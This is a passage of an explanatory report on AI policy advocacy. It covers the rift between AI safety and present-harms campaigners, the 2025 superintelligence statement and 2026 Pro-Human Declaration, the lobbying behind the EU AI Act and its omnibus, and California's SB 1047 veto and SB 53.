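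The more plausible harm is that campaigners never started some work they could have done together. Arnold and Toner, for example, proposed that federal agencies buy certain AI systems only after an independent audit, and that a public body supervise the auditors, as one already does for accountants. Campaigners who don't speak to each other are unlikely to draft such a plan together. It would be hard to prove that this lack of contact prevented one, and Arnold and Toner didn't try.

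Bristow and colleagues worried less about lobbyists than about people being sorted into teams. When opinions come in fixed bundles, few people hold a mix of views from both sides, and those people are best able to explain each side to the other. The labels make this worse, because "safety" implies that a wrongful arrest caused by faulty software is not a safety problem, and "near term" suggests that bias will soon go away.

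Bristow and colleagues do not think the whole dispute is a misunderstanding, because the camps weigh people's interests differently as well as disagreeing about the facts. Safety researchers tend to count everyone equally, including people not yet born, while present-harms researchers give priority to those who are worst off. Bristow and colleagues support their warning about polarisation with examples from climate change and COVID-19, but do not identify an AI policy that polarisation has blocked.

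Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, found that demands for the other camp to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp, though he had expected them from both. The safety researchers who spoke to him hardly ever objected to work on bias, only to being told that their own work was pernicious. His finding is partly an impression from conversations with his own side. Bristow and colleagues report that present-harms researchers complained that safety advocates dismissed their concerns as "pet issues" and gloated over press coverage. A camp that believes it is winning attention also has less need to ask the other to step aside.

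Häggström adds a third party, the accelerationists, who think that too much regulation is the real danger. He regards the other two camps as natural allies against them, but the camps don't always align this way. In a public debate in June 2023, LeCun, an accelerationist, and the ethics researcher Melanie Mitchell argued against Bengio and the Future of Life Institute's Max Tegmark. The philosopher Émile Torres instead groups safety advocates with accelerationists, because both movements have roots in the same futurist ideas and, Torres expects, will want superintelligence once somebody solves the control problem. Häggström finds some support for this in how the leading companies behave. He also accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Hinton unfairly. They quoted him saying that smarter-than-human AI is a more serious threat than bias, but cut the end of the sentence, where he said that bias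 needed urgent attention.

### The 2025 statement and the 2026 declaration

The Future of Life Institute recruited much more widely for its next big letter, the Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Hinton among the signatories. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, also signed, as did a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and several Nobel laureates. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered the statement.

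The demand had also changed. The 2023 letter set a date and a threshold, while the new statement set no deadline and would prohibit only superintelligence, so ordinary AI products could continue. Its preface mentioned the loss of jobs, civil liberties and dignity as well as extinction, which gave readers who cared about those losses a reason to sign.

The institute published a poll with the letter. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, while 5 percent supported the unregulated status quo. Tegmark concluded from this that 95 percent "don't want a race to superintelligence", but the poll does not support that claim, because the other 31 percent may have had no opinion or wanted something in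 between.

The institute's announcement named no head of a leading AI company, though several had signed the extinction statement in 2023. It also named none of the four people who wrote the reply to the pause letter. Müller and Spielkamp had published AlgorithmWatch's objections the month before the institute's statement, but their reasons would apply to it. They argue that debating how to control superintelligence treats its arrival as settled and pushes aside the question of which AI systems people want at all. A prohibition partly meets this objection because it assumes that people can choose not to build superintelligence, but it does not address the systems already in use.

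The institute then tried to turn a list of names into a coalition. In early January 2026 it brought about 90 people to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans, including church leaders, union representatives, progressive organisers and supporters of President Trump. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that none of them knew who else was coming. Unlike at Asilomar, the organisers invited nobody from the AI industry, because they had found that companies came to dominate such meetings. Every position in the final text had the approval of at least 94 percent of those present.

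*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* came out on 4 March 2026 with 33 principles. It repeats the prohibition on superintelligence almost word for word. Other principles would require an off-switch for powerful systems and tests of chatbots' effect on suicidal thoughts before release, deny AI legal personhood, and impose prison sentences on executives for some harms to children. The American Federation of Teachers, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and Public Citizen endorsed it.

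The most surprising name was Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, which runs a private messaging service. In 2023 she had dismissed existential risk from AI as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists her among the endorsers but gives no reason. She may have changed her mind about superintelligence, or she may have signed for the principles on privacy and concentrated power and put up with the rest.

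Such a broad group also had to leave some subjects out of the declaration. None of its principles mentions racial or sex discrimination, the central concern of civil rights groups. The Leadership Conference, the American Civil Liberties Union and EPIC are missing from its list of endorsing organisations. They may have declined or never been asked. The text also omits data centres, which divide the unions, and preemption. The institute first claimed the AFL-CIO as a signatory, then had to correct this because only the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body, had signed.

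| Document | Main demand | Some who signed | Some who objected or were absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six-month halt to training the largest models | Bengio, Russell, Musk | Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major, Mitchell |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | No specific policy | Hinton, Altman, Hassabis | Whittaker dismissed the risk |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public support | Hinton, Bannon, Rice | Heads of the leading AI companies |
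| Pro-Human Declaration, March 2026 | The same prohibition, plus 32 other principles | Teachers' and performers' unions, Whittaker, Bannon | Industry, by design; the largest civil rights groups |

Congress has not enacted the prohibition, but that is weak evidence about the coalition's unity, because neither document was a bill and the prohibition would restrain some of the richest companies in the world. Randi Weingarten, whose teachers' union helped draft the declaration, told Nguyen that her union alone could put only limited pressure on lawmakers, who would be more nervous if churches and other unions joined in. Her reasoning fits the research on diverse coalitions, but that research concerns groups that backed a particular bill or rule. Endorsers of a principle such as "AI monopolies must be avoided" do not yet know whether they agree on the wording of a law.

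### A halt or incremental rules

Safety advocates also disagree among themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did much to start the field, wants to stop the development of more advanced AI, as do PauseAI and the protest group Stop the AI Race. Others prefer rules that a legislature might pass soon, such as independent audits and binding safety standards. Those who want a halt reply that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, so a well-audited company could still build something that kills everyone.

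Some advocates think that demanding a halt too early did lasting damage. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalled that he had refused to sign the pause letter but was glad it existed, which he now considers a mistake. He wrote that opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, as though they all wanted a pause in 2023, and that it weakened the extinction statement, which he thought much better. If he is right, the letter had a harmful radical flank effect, though his evidence is his own experience, not a measurement. He signed the 2025 statement because it would restrict only systems that might plausibly be superintelligent.

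Dean Ball, a policy writer who favours practical, incremental work, refused to sign the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. He argued that a worldwide ban would need a worldwide enforcer, which could have almost unchecked power. He also couldn't see how research would continue if nobody could build a system before showing that it was safe. Tegmark answered that campaigners had rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball thought child labour was far easier to police. He added that he would have kept quiet if the statement had said never to build superintelligence, because his objection was to the promise to lift the ban. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he had thought that clause was a concession to people like Ball.

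In 2026 the argument turned to whether the safety movement needs wider public support. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that a Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco that March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. One of the protesters' demands was that each AI company promise to pause if all the others did. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a group that organises across party lines, told Transformer that this message would never draw a large crowd, but that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres would. He considers these issues symptoms of the problem that worries safety advocates, which is that a few investors and executives hold enormous power and answer to nobody.

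The commentator Anton Leicht had argued the opposite in a September 2025 essay, "Don't Build An AI Safety Movement". He thinks that safety advocates' main assets are their experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could destroy both. Such a movement may also demand bad policies. Above all, he expects a movement that takes up everyone's concerns to drop the risk of extinction when a law is being written.

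Events in 2025 and 2026 partly supported his point about credibility. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement. It parted with him little more than two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said that a proper reaction to the AI race would be to "burn down" the laboratories. He said he regretted the language. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. The man police arrested had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer's article countered that climate campaigners have warned the public of disaster for decades without causing the violence one might expect, and that a movement gives angry people something better to do.

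MIRI treated mass persuasion as a distraction for decades, but it has now chosen to appeal to the public. Its president, Nate Soares, toured with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and spoke at the March protest. In February, he and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, met Senator Bernie Sanders at their offices.

Leicht's fear that extinction risk will be dropped is harder to judge. The Pro-Human Declaration kept the prohibition on superintelligence even though most of its principles dealt with other things, which supports McCoy. But keeping 33 principles in a bill is harder than listing them in a declaration, as civil rights groups learned when the 2024 privacy bill lost its sections on discrimination. Safety groups in a broad coalition would face the same danger, and existential risk came last among the AI themes that Trippenbach and colleagues tested with the public. Staying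 out would not protect them, since Congress can just as easily leave out the concerns of people who never built a constituency.

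## The EU AI Act: rival groups pressing for the same rules separately

The European Union (EU) adopted a comprehensive law on AI in 2024. The groups trying to strengthen it never formed a single coalition. Digital rights groups, the main European part of the present-harms camp, campaigned chiefly against surveillance and discrimination. Safety groups wanted the law to impose duties on the companies that build the most capable models. Their demands overlapped, but the two sides usually made them in separate letters and meetings.

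### A law about uses

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by how risky their uses were. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses in eight areas, including employment, policing and migration. For some other systems, such as chatbots, it only required disclosure that they were AI. Nearly all other systems faced no new rules.

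The developers of general-purpose models, which other companies can adapt to many tasks, largely avoided the high-risk requirements too. A language model has no single intended use, so it did not fit any high-risk category. A company that built a hiring tool on one had to meet the requirements, even though it might never have seen the model's training data.

### Two campaigns with different priorities

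In November 2021, 114 organisations signed *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), drafted by the network European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now and eight others. The signatories wanted to ban emotion recognition, predictive policing and the use of facial recognition to identify people in public. They also wanted to require every organisation to assess a high-risk system's effect on people's rights before using it, and to let the people affected demand an explanation and seek redress. None of their nine goals, published a year before ChatGPT's release, concerned general-purpose models.

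The Future of Life Institute had opened a Brussels office that summer, with a staff of three. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) asked for developers of general-purpose systems to look for foreseeable misuse and to have an independent body assess each system before sale. The paper based its case on the risk that one flaw in a widely used model could spread to hundreds of products, not on the risk of extinction. Its examples, including a model with an anti-Muslim bias and another that revealed personal data, were ones a digital rights group might have chosen. Like EDRi's coalition, the institute also wanted a wider ban on manipulative AI.

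Accounts of the institute's influence differ. NEWS.am, summarising a Politico report from November 2022, said it had shaped some of the Act's most disputed parts, to the disadvantage of Google and Microsoft. But three months later, the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory concluded in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) that pressure from technology companies had led both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, to put off decisions on general-purpose AI. Both accounts could be right, since getting a subject into a draft is easier than securing binding duties.

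### The AI Now brief

In April 2023, weeks after the pause letter had set Timnit Gebru and the Future of Life Institute against each other, Gebru helped write a brief that supported one of the institute's main demands in Brussels. *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Kak, Myers West and colleagues, 2023) argued that the Act should cover general-purpose models from their development onwards. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, led the work with Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute and others.

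They reasoned that some harms begin in the model itself. A model that has memorised private phone numbers may reveal them in any product built on it, and the company selling the product usually can't inspect or change the training data. Only the developer can fix the problem at its source. They also criticised a clause in the Council's text that let developers avoid responsibility by stating in the instructions that customers must not use the model for high-risk purposes. They argued that large companies would add the disclaimer and leave smaller ones with the liability.

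More than 50 people and organisations signed the brief. They included Meredith Whittaker and AlgorithmWatch's Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp, all critics of talk about existential risk. But the signatories also included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Olle Häggström and several researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI. No safety group signed as an institution, and the Future of Life Institute was absent. The brief's arguments concerned bias, privacy and hate speech, so signatories could endorse its recommendations without taking a position on extinction.

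That July, Brakel and Uuk (2023) attacked the same disclaimer in the institute's own *FLI Position Paper*. They also asked for developers to check who their customers were and how they used the model, partly to stop people from using AI to make weapons. They again wanted independent assessment of every general-purpose system. Kak and colleagues were warier of tests. They thought evaluation methods were too immature for a law to endorse a narrow set, because companies could pass without making their models much safer. By campaigning separately, the groups could leave this disagreement to lawmakers instead of having to settle it themselves, as a coalition would have.

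EDRi's coalition had by then added general-purpose AI to its demands. In Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, issued as the final negotiations began in 2023, the coalition called for "a clear set of obligations" on developers. This demand came near the end of a long list covering surveillance, policing, migration and redress. The Future of Life Institute did not sign the statement.

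### France, Germany and Italy resist

The position Parliament agreed in June 2023 would require developers of foundation models, a term that largely overlaps with general-purpose models, to address foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Parliament did not present the law as protection against extinction. Vanham (2023), in *EU’s new A.I. regulation looks past ‘existential risks’*, reported one member's view that the law was about technology's role in everyday life.

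Parliament, the Council and the Commission then began a trilogue, the private negotiation over a law's final text. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. Later that month the three countries proposed codes of conduct with no penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023). Under the proposal, developers would publish technical information about their models, and the law itself would regulate only the products.

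The three governments wanted to protect European companies. Fortune (2023) pointed to Berlin's enthusiasm for the German developer Aleph Alpha and to lobbying for the Paris start-up Mistral by Cédric O, a former French digital minister. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. It concluded that the two start-ups had "tipped the scales" after months of lobbying by Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Table.Media (2023) reported that the main German and French industry associations also wrote to the negotiators to oppose the proposed rules.

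Advocacy groups had much less access to lawmakers than industry did. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) found that two-thirds of the 277 meetings on AI that members of Parliament registered between January and mid-October 2023 were with industry, and about a tenth were with civil society. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of clauses. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and meeting counts do not measure influence, but it is hard to dispute that industry had more resources.

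The two camps opposed the three governments at the same time but with different emphases. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* argued that companies could ignore voluntary codes and that product makers could not fix flaws in a model they had not built. Amnesty International (2023) also told the three governments to stop delaying, then turned to surveillance, welfare systems and border control. A group of experts sent another letter to the three countries' leaders (Euronews, 2023).

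The groups sometimes worked together. About two weeks before the final talks, the Future of Life Institute signed Avaaz's *A Call for Strong Protections of Fundamental Rights*, which asked negotiators to keep the rights assessments and reject self-regulation for general-purpose models. Corporate Europe Observatory also signed, although in *Byte by byte* that autumn it had criticised the focus on existential risk as a distraction from present harms. Avaaz, Corporate Europe Observatory and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe signed both this statement and the EDRi coalition's earlier one. EDRi, Access Now and Amnesty were not among the signatories of Avaaz's statement.

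### What each camp got

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. The table compares the main demands with the law the EU adopted in 2024.

| Demand | Who made it | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ban facial recognition that identifies people in public | Digital rights groups | Bans live use by police, with exceptions for cases such as terrorist threats |
| Ban emotion recognition | Digital rights groups | Bans it in workplaces and schools, with medical and safety exceptions |
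| Assess effects on rights before high-risk uses | Digital rights groups, Future of Life Institute | Applies to public bodies and some private companies |
| Cover national security uses | Digital rights groups | Exempts them |
| Give companies no say in whether their system is high-risk | Digital rights groups | Lets companies exempt some systems through their own assessment |
| Put duties on developers of general-purpose models | Both camps, AI Now brief | Documentation for most models, risk testing only for the most powerful |
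| Require independent assessment of general-purpose models before sale | Future of Life Institute | No such requirement |

The strictest duties on models depend on how much computing power a developer used in training. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer has to test it for dangerous behaviour and reduce the risks. The definition of systemic risk, quoted in Fortune (2025), covers both public security and fundamental rights, so either camp could use it.

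In 2024 the threshold covered almost no models. Corporate Europe Observatory, a watchdog, thought only GPT-4 exceeded it, while *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) also included Google's Gemini. Corporate Europe Observatory considered the outcome a victory for the companies, and Mistral's chief executive called the Act "perfectly manageable". The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, called the threshold the best method available but warned that weak enforcement could make the Act "a paper tiger".

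The details came later, in a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Companies lobbied the Commission to weaken the code, according to two watchdogs cited in Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. The final version, from July 2025, names four risks that developers of the most powerful models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them, so the safety camp did better here than the digital rights groups, although the law's definition had included the concerns of both.

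### The simplification package

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus on AI" to simplify the Act and delay parts of it. Talks broke down in April 2026, mainly over machinery and medical devices, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. Negotiators reached a deal in May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and Parliament and the Council both approved it in June. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) described the package as the first formal amendments to the Act. The package took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

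Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products, according to the European Outdoor Group's *Council final green light on AI Omnibus*. Lawmakers also added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which create fake nude images of real people (European Parliament, 2026).

Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reported that digital rights groups thought the EU's wider deregulation drive went too far, while industry thought it was too slow. In January, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) had traced the proposals to the demands of large technology companies. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, objected that the omnibus had removed machinery from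 the rules that apply directly. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent protections into machinery law, and until then the driver of an AI-assisted forklift has weaker safeguards. By contrast, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act overregulation and thinks the omnibus mostly bought time.

It is unclear whether digital rights and safety groups coordinated against the omnibus. Digital rights groups had more to lose, because the delay applied to the high-risk rules, which matter most to them and to unions. The duties on general-purpose models had already begun to apply in August 2025, and in April 2026 the Future of Life Institute was advising the Commission on how to enforce them (Uuk, 2026, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*). The institute may also have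 worked on the omnibus, but a group has less reason to spend limited staff time opposing a delay that doesn't affect the rules it cares about most.

### Did working separately cost them anything?

Both camps got rules into the Act despite lobbying separately. The Act was long enough to include both a ban on emotion recognition in schools and a testing requirement for large models, so neither camp had to give up its own demand for the other to succeed. American privacy advocates had faced a harder choice because preemption would have taken existing rights away from some of them.

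A formal coalition might not have won much more. Over a hundred organisations signed a statement against letting companies decide whether their own systems were high-risk, and Parliament's lawyers also criticised the proposal, but negotiators largely kept it. The exemptions for police and national security came from governments that wanted to use the technology, and a few safety researchers would probably not have changed those governments' minds. The camps already agreed on the main point about general-purpose models.

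ChatGPT probably did more than either campaign to get those models covered. The Future of Life Institute had asked for duties on developers in May 2022, but Parliament's lead negotiators did not propose treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk until March 2023, four months after its release. The earlier work still helped, because lawmakers already had draft wording when the subject became urgent.

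If working separately hurt the groups, it most likely did so in the final bargaining. Parliament had to settle the rules on models and the limits on police surveillance in the same talks, so its negotiators could have given way on one to protect the other. Two camps with separate priorities would have struggled to tell them which concessions to refuse. However, Corporate Europe Observatory does not describe such a trade in its account of the talks.

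EU lawmaking made separate campaigns less risky than they would be in Washington. The Commission's proposals usually become law in some form, so advocates were mostly arguing about what the Act would contain. *David and Goliath* (2019), a paper on EU privacy lobbying, also points out that the Commission, Parliament and Council call for different lobbying strategies. Groups with different contacts can divide that work without planning to.

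No single government could block the Act in the Council. Blocking a law there normally takes at least four countries with more than 35 percent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half the population but were one country short, which gave them a strong reason to bargain. In the US Senate, 41 opponents can stop most bills, so a quarrel among advocates that loses a bill one or two supporters can do much more damage there.

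## State laws on frontier models: California's veto, its later law, and New York and Illinois

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, then the most ambitious American attempt to regulate frontier models. A year later he signed a weaker bill by the same state senator. New York's legislature passed its own frontier model bill a few months before he signed, and Illinois's legislature passed one the following year.

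### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) described the final version as covering models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a computing threshold. That threshold was 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The bill also covered expensive modified versions of such models.

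A developer would have had to write a safety protocol, publish it with sensitive parts removed, protect the model from theft, and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. Before releasing the model, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. Critical harms included mass casualties from biological or nuclear weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the attorney general could have sued.

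Wiener had already softened the bill by then. He dropped a proposed regulatory division, criminal penalties for perjury and some of the attorney general's power to act before any harm occurred. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Some advocates complained that the result was a watered-down compromise.

### Who wanted it and who didn't

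The sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a June hearing, lists 39 supporters. Most were safety groups, AI start-ups and investors, but they also included the state council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and the Latino Community Foundation.

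The coalition grew over the summer. More than 125 actors, directors and musicians, including the leaders of SAG-AFTRA, asked Newsom to sign SB 1047, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024). The group thanked him for signing bills a week earlier that protected performers' digital likenesses, and argued that SB 1047 was "about protecting everyone". SAG-AFTRA itself and the National Organization for Women sent similar letters. The sponsors also counted the state's labour federation, the ironworkers and ParentsTogether as supporters.

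AI researchers were divided. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist with her own AI start-up, thought it would stop people from building on openly released models, because the original developer might shut those models down. The committee had already responded to this fear in its June analysis, pointing out that developers only had to be able to shut down copies they controlled. But Li and other critics also worried that liability might make companies reluctant to release models openly at all.

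The companies also split, with Google, Meta and OpenAI opposing the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier models instead. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks* reported that Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Eight of California's Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi also opposed it. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had already written to Wiener that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored discrimination, misinformation, deepfakes and lost jobs (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Wiener replied that other bills dealt with many of those problems. The Nation (2024) published a rebuttal of Lofgren's claim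 that companies would have to follow safety guidance that did not exist yet. The bill only required them to consider such guidance.

Trade groups also made Lofgren's argument, which is the distraction hypothesis applied to a bill. In Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, a director of the industry association compared the bill to *Blade Runner* and urged lawmakers to address "real-life bad actors and harms" instead.

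Present-harms groups themselves were quieter. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, a local surveillance watchdog, registered as "support if amended". In its March letter, EFF (2024) presented SB 1047 as a bill to set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, which was one of the bill's least disputed provisions. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, came closest to using Lofgren's argument. Its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) asked Newsom to look for alternatives that addressed "concrete AI risks", though Mozilla's main objection was the harm to open-source software. The American Civil Liberties Union and the other large civil rights organisations do not appear on either side of the committee's list. They may have had doubts about the bill or been busy with other bills.

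The journalist Garrison Lovely, who had spent months reporting on the two AI camps, argued during the fight that they should recognise what they had in common. In Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, he blamed the industry for blocking safety rules.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office. That was five votes short of the two-thirds of all members needed to override a veto.

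In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model. It would apply strict standards to a large system even for trivial tasks, without considering whether the system handled sensitive data or made important decisions. Finally, he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

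He did not accept Lofgren's view that the risks were too hypothetical to regulate. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and said he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. But he contrasted SB 1047 with bills on "specific, known risks", such as deepfakes and threats to privacy. By his own count he signed 17 other AI bills from that session, according to Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*

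Supporters of the bill attributed the veto to industry lobbying instead. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had hired a lobbyist close to Newsom, and that Ron Conway, a large Democratic donor with stakes in several AI companies, had lobbied hard against the bill. This shows that the industry had access to the governor, but not that access changed his mind. Newsom made the supporters' explanation more plausible when he told the Los Angeles Times that a bill like this one "depends on who the last person on the call was".

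The division among advocates probably contributed little to the veto. The bill had already passed the legislature, and unions, performers and a leading women's organisation had asked Newsom to sign it. The opponents with the most influence over him were technology companies, donors and members of his own party in Congress. Endorsements from the main civil rights groups might have made it harder for Lofgren to argue that the bill neglected discrimination, but she and her colleagues also objected on other grounds, including open-source software and the state of safety research.

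### SB 53, a law about disclosure

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations. Li, who had campaigned against SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders. In June 2025 the group recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. Wiener then expanded SB 53 to carry out many of these recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

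The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing that September, calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor".

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Money threshold | Training cost above $100 million | Strictest duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
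| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, 30 percent for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

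For a model at SB 1047's cost threshold, 10 percent would have been $10 million. SB 53 also leaves the content of the safety framework largely to the company. A developer has to explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't set a maximum level of risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Companies generally have 15 days to report serious safety incidents to the state.

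The bill had been stronger in July, when the committee approved it 10 to 0. That version required independent audits from 2030, allowed fines of up to $10 million and protected contractors who reported dangers. Wiener cut all three in early September to address industry objections. He also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, even though Newsom's experts had cautioned against judging risk by a company's size.

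Days later Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that SB 1047 had given him "mixed feelings" because precise testing rules would soon be out of date. Anthropic wrote to the committee that SB 53 would mostly formalise what the company and its main competitors already did. The industry's trade associations remained opposed. The California Chamber of Commerce and two allies argued that small developers could also build dangerous models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek.

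The coalition behind SB 53 seemed less specialised in AI. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, joined by the Secure AI Project. Supporters included the state's labour federation, SEIU California, Common Sense Media, ParentsTogether and the Future of Life Institute, and Oakland Privacy moved from conditional to full support. StateScoop reported that the Center for Digital Democracy and other technology watchdogs also urged Newsom to sign. The committee's list does not include the Electronic Frontier Foundation or the large civil rights organisations.

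The real growth was smaller, because the committee's 2024 list dates from June, before many of SB 1047's supporters had joined. Some groups on the 2025 list may also have endorsed the bill when it still included audits, since the committee warned that they might not have had time to react to the cuts.

### One senator, one governor and two results

Wiener wrote both bills and Newsom decided on both, but much else differed. The second bill required less of companies, had an AI developer's endorsement and followed a report that Newsom had ordered. AI systems had also become more capable, and a year of debate had made legislators familiar with the subject. Any of these differences could have changed the outcome, and two bills are too few to separate their effects.

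Comparing the two bills is more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming one. Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 covered only the largest models cannot have been decisive by itself, because SB 53, which he signed, has the same computing threshold and puts its strictest duties on even fewer companies. He could argue, though, that narrow scope matters less in a law that mainly requires disclosure. The absence of civil rights groups can't explain the veto either, since they were also missing from the list for SB 53. A varied coalition was clearly not enough in 2024, though it may have helped in 2025.

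Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, thinks SB 1047 had to fail before SB 53 could succeed. In a May 2026 interview, she said that through SB 1047, legislators were introduced to frontier regulation, Encode formed a working relationship with Wiener's office, and the coalition learned to work together. The bill also caught Newsom's attention, she said, and led him to appoint the experts whose recommendations became the core of SB 53. She added that experienced safety advocates in the negotiations had won coverage of models that companies use internally before releasing them.

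Revanur's account fits the record in several places. Newsom appointed the experts after the veto, SB 53 draws on their report, and developers must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, though the September amendments kept those summaries confidential. But Revanur co-sponsored both bills, so she has reason to see the defeat as useful preparation. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, California would have had a stronger law a year earlier and would not have needed SB 53. Her evidence makes it plausible that the campaign for SB 1047 helped SB 53, but not that SB 1047 had to fail first.

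### What happened to the unions' and parents' bills

Newsom decided on several other AI bills in autumn 2025, and two causes whose leading groups had supported SB 53 did worse.

| Bill | Cause | Main requirement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Large developers disclose how they manage it | Signed |
| SB 7 | Automated management | Employers tell workers about such systems and have a person review some decisions to discipline or fire them | Vetoed |
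| AB 1064 | Children's chatbots | Companies keep companion chatbots from children if certain harms are foreseeable | Vetoed |
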